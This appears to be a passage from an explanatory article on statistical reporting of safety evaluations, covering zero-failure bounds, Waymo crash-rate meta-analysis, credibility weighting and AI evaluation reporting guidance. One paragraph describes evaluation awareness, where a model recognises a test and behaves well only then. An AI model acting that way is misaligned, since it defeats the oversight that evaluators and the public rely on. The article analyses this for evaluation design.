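The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to AI safety tests. Showing that a harm rate is below 1% takes 299 trials with no harmful results. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough to show that the rate is below about 0.6%. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 prompts.

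The limit applies only to the condition tested. Three hundred trips without a failure in dry daylight would put the robot's failure rate in those conditions below 1%, but its night-time rate could still be 10%. The trials must also be independent. For 1,000 failure-free answers to 100 requests, each worded ten ways, the limit is 0.3% if the wordings fail independently and 3% if they always fail together.

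Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean result favours a lower harm rate. A model with a harm rate of 0.5% is about 14 times as likely to pass all 520 prompts as a model with a rate of 1%, so a clean result is strong evidence for the lower rate. If the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the safer model is only 1.3 times as likely to pass, so a clean result is very weak evidence for the lower rate. At these rates, one failure in 520 prompts would favour the higher rate by a factor of about 1.5.

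A failed attack can be much better evidence of safety than a harmless answer to an ordinary prompt. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a red-team method breaks 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If it fails on a new model, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. If safe models answer 0.05% of ordinary prompts harmfully and unsafe models 0.1%, it would take about 4,400 harmless answers to shift the odds as much. But if the method also breaks 90% of safe models, its failure is no evidence either way. Reports of an attack's success rate therefore have to include its success rate against models known to be safe.

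Evaluation awareness can undermine the rule. If a model recognises a test and behaves well throughout, all the clean trials result from a single change in its behaviour. Kaur notes that this limits how much we can learn from the clean trials, however many there are.

### A table by condition

Publishing results by condition lets readers reweight them for their own mix of conditions. The delivery robot's makers could publish the following table, which uses Wilson intervals and assumes that 5% of deliveries happen in snow.

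| Condition | Share of deployment | Trips | Failures | Failure rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 47.5% | 9,000 | 90 | 1.0% (0.8–1.2%) |
| Daytime rain | 28.5% | 900 | 18 | 2.0% (1.3–3.1%) |
| Night | 19.0% | 100 | 10 | 10.0% (5.5–17.4%) |
| Snow | 5.0% | 0 | – | Not tested |

A hospital that wanted the robot only in the daytime, with rain on half the trips, could work out an expected rate of 1.5%. Leaving out the snow row would suggest that the table covered all deliveries.

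Readers tend to look for the worst row of such a table, but in a long table the worst result is partly due to chance. Suppose the makers test 20 neighbourhoods with 100 trips in each, and the true failure rate is 5% everywhere. There is a 73% chance that at least one neighbourhood has nine or more failures, and a 44% chance that at least one has ten or more. Ten failures give an interval of 5.5% to 17.4%, which excludes the true rate. If the makers repeated the test in the worst neighbourhood, they would find a rate of about 5% on average, and they might credit the improvement to changes they had made in the meantime.

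The best check is to run new trips in the worst neighbourhood and keep them separate from the trips that identified it as the worst. The makers can also widen every interval, using 3.02 standard errors instead of 1.96, so that all 20 are correct together at least 95% of the time. The interval for ten failures then becomes about 4% to 23%. Night-time in the robot's table would pass either check, because 10 failures in 100 trips are far too many to be bad luck if the true rate is 1% or 2%. Austin, the worst of the four cities in the IIHS study of Waymo, would pass neither, because it had only two crashes.

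### Random effects and a new city

A table describes only the tested conditions. To forecast the rate in a new condition, statisticians can use a random-effects model, which treats the tested conditions as a sample from a wider population of conditions, each with its own true rate. The DerSimonian–Laird method, widely used to combine medical trials, estimates the average and spread of those true rates.

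The IIHS study's ratios of Waymo's crash rate to the human rate illustrate the method. The calculation uses the natural logarithms of these ratios, so that half and double the human rate are equally far from no difference. If the human rates are again treated as exact, sampling error gives the log ratio for a city with N Waymo crashes a variance of about 1/N.

| City | Ratio | Log ratio | Crashes (N) | Weight in step 4 |
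|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.238 | −1.435 | 31 | 2.63 |
| San Francisco | 0.650 | −0.431 | 25 | 2.58 |
| Los Angeles | 0.289 | −1.241 | 6 | 1.94 |
| Austin | 1.034 | 0.033 | 2 | 1.18 |
| Total | | | 64 | 8.33 |

1. Average the log ratios, weighting each city by its crashes. This gives −62.65 / 64 = −0.979, or a ratio of 0.38.
2. Measure how far the cities are from that average: Q = Σ N × (log ratio + 0.979)² = 6.46 + 7.51 + 0.41 + 2.05 = 16.4. If all four had the same true ratio, Q would average 3, which is the number of cities minus one.
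3. Convert the excess into a between-city variance, τ² = (Q − 3) / (ΣN − ΣN²/ΣN) = 13.44 / 38.59 = 0.348. Its square root, τ, is the between-city standard deviation, 0.59.
4. Average the log ratios again, this time with weights of 1 / (1/N + τ²). The result is −0.871, a ratio of 0.42. Its standard error is 1/√8.33 = 0.347, so the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 0.21 to 0.83.
5. For a single new city, add the between-city variance to the uncertainty of the average: √(0.348 + 0.347²) = 0.684. Multiply by 4.30, the value from the t distribution with two degrees of freedom (the number of cities minus two). The 95% prediction interval is −0.871 ± 2.94 on the log scale, or a ratio of about 0.02 to 8.

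On these figures, Waymo's crash rate in a new city could be anywhere from 0.02 to 8 times the human rate. The study's own interval for the four cities combined was only 0.25 to 0.40 times the human rate.

The average of 0.42 is also higher than the study's 0.32 because it describes a typical city instead of a typical mile. Austin, for example, has 3% of the weight in step 1 but 14% in step 4.

With only four cities, these numbers are just an illustration. A standard 95% interval for τ, calculated with the Q-profile method, runs from about 0.19 to 2.5. The confidence interval in step 4 does not account for the uncertainty in τ. Replacing 1.96 with the corresponding value from a t distribution with three degrees of freedom would widen that interval to about 0.14 to 1.26, so it would no longer exclude a ratio of 1. Some statisticians prefer three degrees of freedom for the prediction interval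 too, which would narrow it to about 0.05 to 3.7.

The normal approximation is also poor for Austin, which had two crashes. It gives an interval of 0.26 to 4.1, while the exact Poisson calculation gives 0.13 to 3.7. Most of the evidence for a difference between cities comes from Phoenix and San Francisco, so the spread remains large without Austin (τ is about 0.59).

Much of that difference comes from human drivers, whose crash rate a forecaster can look up before a service opens. It may therefore be better to forecast Waymo's own crash rate and then divide by the new city's human rate. Applying the same five steps to Waymo's crashes per million miles gives a τ of about 0.15, an average of 1.3 and a prediction interval of roughly 0.5 to 3.4. In a city where people crash 4 times per million miles, that interval becomes a Waymo-to-human ratio of about 0.13 to 0.84. This narrower range assumes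 that Waymo's rate doesn't depend on the local human rate. The estimate of τ is also uncertain, because data from only four cities are consistent with a much larger value.

Both forecasts assume that the new city is like a random draw from the same population as the first four. But Waymo chose those cities, so even an interval as wide as 0.02 to 8 is not guaranteed to hold for Denver in the snow.

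### Partial pooling

The random-effects model can also improve the estimates for the original cities. Austin's ratio of 1.03 is too uncertain to take at face value, but replacing it with the average would ignore the evidence there is. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two:

estimate = Z × (city's own result) + (1 − Z) × (average of all cities)

Insurers have long used this method to price risks with short claims histories, and they call Z the credibility weight. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, adapts it to robotaxis. For results on a log scale, Jang derives the weight

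Z = N × τ² / (N × τ² + 1)

so a city's own record counts for more if it has many crashes or if cities differ a lot. Using the τ² of 0.348 and the average ratio of 0.42, the IIHS ratios become:

| City | Own ratio | Weight on own record (Z) | Partially pooled ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| San Francisco | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Los Angeles | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Austin | 1.03 | 0.41 | 0.61 |

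Austin's estimate falls from slightly above the human rate to about 40% below it, and Austin is no longer clearly the worst city. The estimates for Phoenix and San Francisco barely change.

Jang's own data are more recent and count every crash of a self-driving Waymo that the company had to report to the federal regulator, whoever was at fault. From June 2025 to April 2026 there were 648 in the same four cities, over an estimated 116 million miles. Jang calculated the weights with the Bühlmann–Straub formula, which insurers have used since 1970:

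Z = miles / (miles + K)

K is the variance of a city's rate over time, per million miles, divided by the variance between cities.

| City | Crashes | Crashes per million miles | Weight (Z) | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These weights imply a K of about 56 million miles, so a city would need that much driving before its own record counted for half of its estimate. That requirement seems high for Austin, where 74 crashes are enough to measure the rate to within about 25%. If the only noise were chance variation in the crash counts, Austin's weight would be about 0.9. Jang instead estimated the noise from how much each city's rate varied between quarters and software versions. Because the rates varied a great deal, they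 are a weaker guide to next year's rates than the crash counts suggest.

Standard pooling treats all cities as equally relevant to one another. Jang tried to improve on this by training a small neural network to measure how similar cities are, using street layouts, census data and past fatal crashes. By this measure, Boston was most like San Francisco, and Denver was most like Austin and Phoenix. A forecast for Boston would therefore rely mostly on data from San Francisco.

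To test this idea, Jang left out each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. A model with one crash rate for all cities did very badly. Models that allowed cities to differ did much better, but using the similarity measure did not improve the predictions. The model that used it had a total score of −30.2, compared with −28.2 for a model that treated cities as equally similar (higher is better).

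Jang attributes this to having only four cities. In a simulation, the similarity measure needed about twelve cities to beat a simpler measure, based on raw city characteristics, 80% of the time. But Jang built the simulated cities so that their crash rates followed the similarity measure. About twelve cities would therefore be needed to detect the advantage if crash rates really do follow the measure, and there is no evidence yet that they do.

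The width of Jang's forecasts for new cities also depends heavily on the Bayesian model's prior, its starting assumption about how much cities are likely to differ, because the data cover so few cities. A common default allows a 5% chance that the between-city standard deviation is above 1.96 on the log scale. At 1.96, a city one standard deviation above average would have seven times the typical crash rate. With this default, the intervals for new cities spanned several orders of magnitude, so Jang halved the prior's scale.

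Even then, the 95% interval for Miami runs from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, and the one for Denver from 0.20 to 3.9. The intervals narrowed because the prior changed, with no new data. An insurer who used such a forecast would need to see the intervals under both settings of the prior.

The central forecasts of 0.68 for Miami, 0.98 for Denver and 1.18 for Boston also look too low, since the lowest of the four cities' observed rates was 2.90. The published formula for new cities appears to leave out the effect of the software version. The model estimates that the version nearly all the cars ran multiplies the rate by about six. Multiplying the three forecasts by six would bring them all into the range of the observed rates.

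### Bounds for an untested condition

If testers have no basis for assuming that a new condition resembles the old ones, they can still calculate bounds, as in the example of the delivery robot in snow. For a system that fails in 1% of cases across 95% of its use and has an unknown failure rate r in the untested 5%,

overall rate = 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × r

The failure rate r in the untested conditions must be between 0% and 100%, so the overall rate is between 0.95% and 5.95%. The width of this range equals the untested share, here 5 percentage points, and more tests in the other conditions can't reduce it. Sampling error adds to this width. If the 1% came from 100 failures in 10,000 trials, the range would be about 0.8% to 6.1%.

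Even a few tests in the neglected condition can narrow the range substantially. If we treat the 1% as exact, the developer needs to show that r is below 21% to claim an overall rate below 2%. By the zero-failure rule, 13 independent trials without a failure would be enough. Sixty such trials would put r below 5% and the overall rate below about 1.2%.

The developer could also assume that the failure rate in the untested condition is at most ten times the rate elsewhere, which would make the overall rate at most 1.45%. That assumption may be reasonable, but readers can judge it only if the developer publishes it next to the range calculated without it.

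### What current guidance asks for

In *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026), Anthropic acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic puts three steps first: define what to measure before testing, check AI graders against human judgement, and report uncertainty so that readers can tell real improvements from noise. Anthropic also wants developers to document their test configurations so that others can repeat the tests.

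Business Standard reports that Anthropic grades whole simulated conversations and fails a model if any reply is inappropriate. This avoids treating related replies as independent, but the failure rate then depends on the length of the conversations, so reports should give both. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of failing, 4.9% of five-reply conversations would fail, but 18.2% of 20-reply conversations would.

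The AAIMES Network guidance recommends that evaluators state the purpose of a test, the context of use it represents, the model version and settings, the extent of human checks on automated scoring, and any conflicts of interest. They should give enough detail for readers to judge how broadly the results apply. Under the guidance, evaluators should sometimes withhold information, such as working jailbreaks or test questions that could end up in a model's training data. They can then describe how they built and checked the test without publishing its contents.

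*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers experiments in which some people work with an AI system and others work without it. It recommends that researchers state the population, task, organisational setting and AI system to which their findings apply, and what further evidence would extend them. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, draws two questions for readers from her training as a biochemist: what did the researchers measure, and which claims does that support?

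Current practice is a long way from this. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 AI models on 635 benchmarks of all kinds. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half the cases. A confidence interval from any one organisation would not normally account for such differences.

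Reuel and colleagues propose labeling each score with its full path, from the family of benchmarks down to the subset of questions and the scoring rule. A reader could then trace an overall safety score to, for example, the Korean jailbreak prompts. This would make tables of scores by condition much easier to assemble, though someone would still have to supply each condition's share of deployment.

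Confidence intervals are the easiest part of this guidance to follow. A useful statement of a result also gives the range across conditions, the weakest evidence within that range, and the conditions left out. For a language model, it would add the model version, the languages, the judge's error rates and how often the model recognised the test. The IIHS result could read as follows:

> From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in 50 million miles on roads other than freeways in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. That is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same urban areas, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75% that covers only sampling error. Results ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 3% more in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes. Three researchers judged which incidents counted as reportable, and the comparison does not adjust for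 time of day or neighbourhood. Four cities are too few for a reliable forecast elsewhere. A rough 95% prediction interval for a new city runs from 98% fewer crashes than human drivers to eight times as many. The result does not cover freeways, regular snow, later software or other companies' cars.
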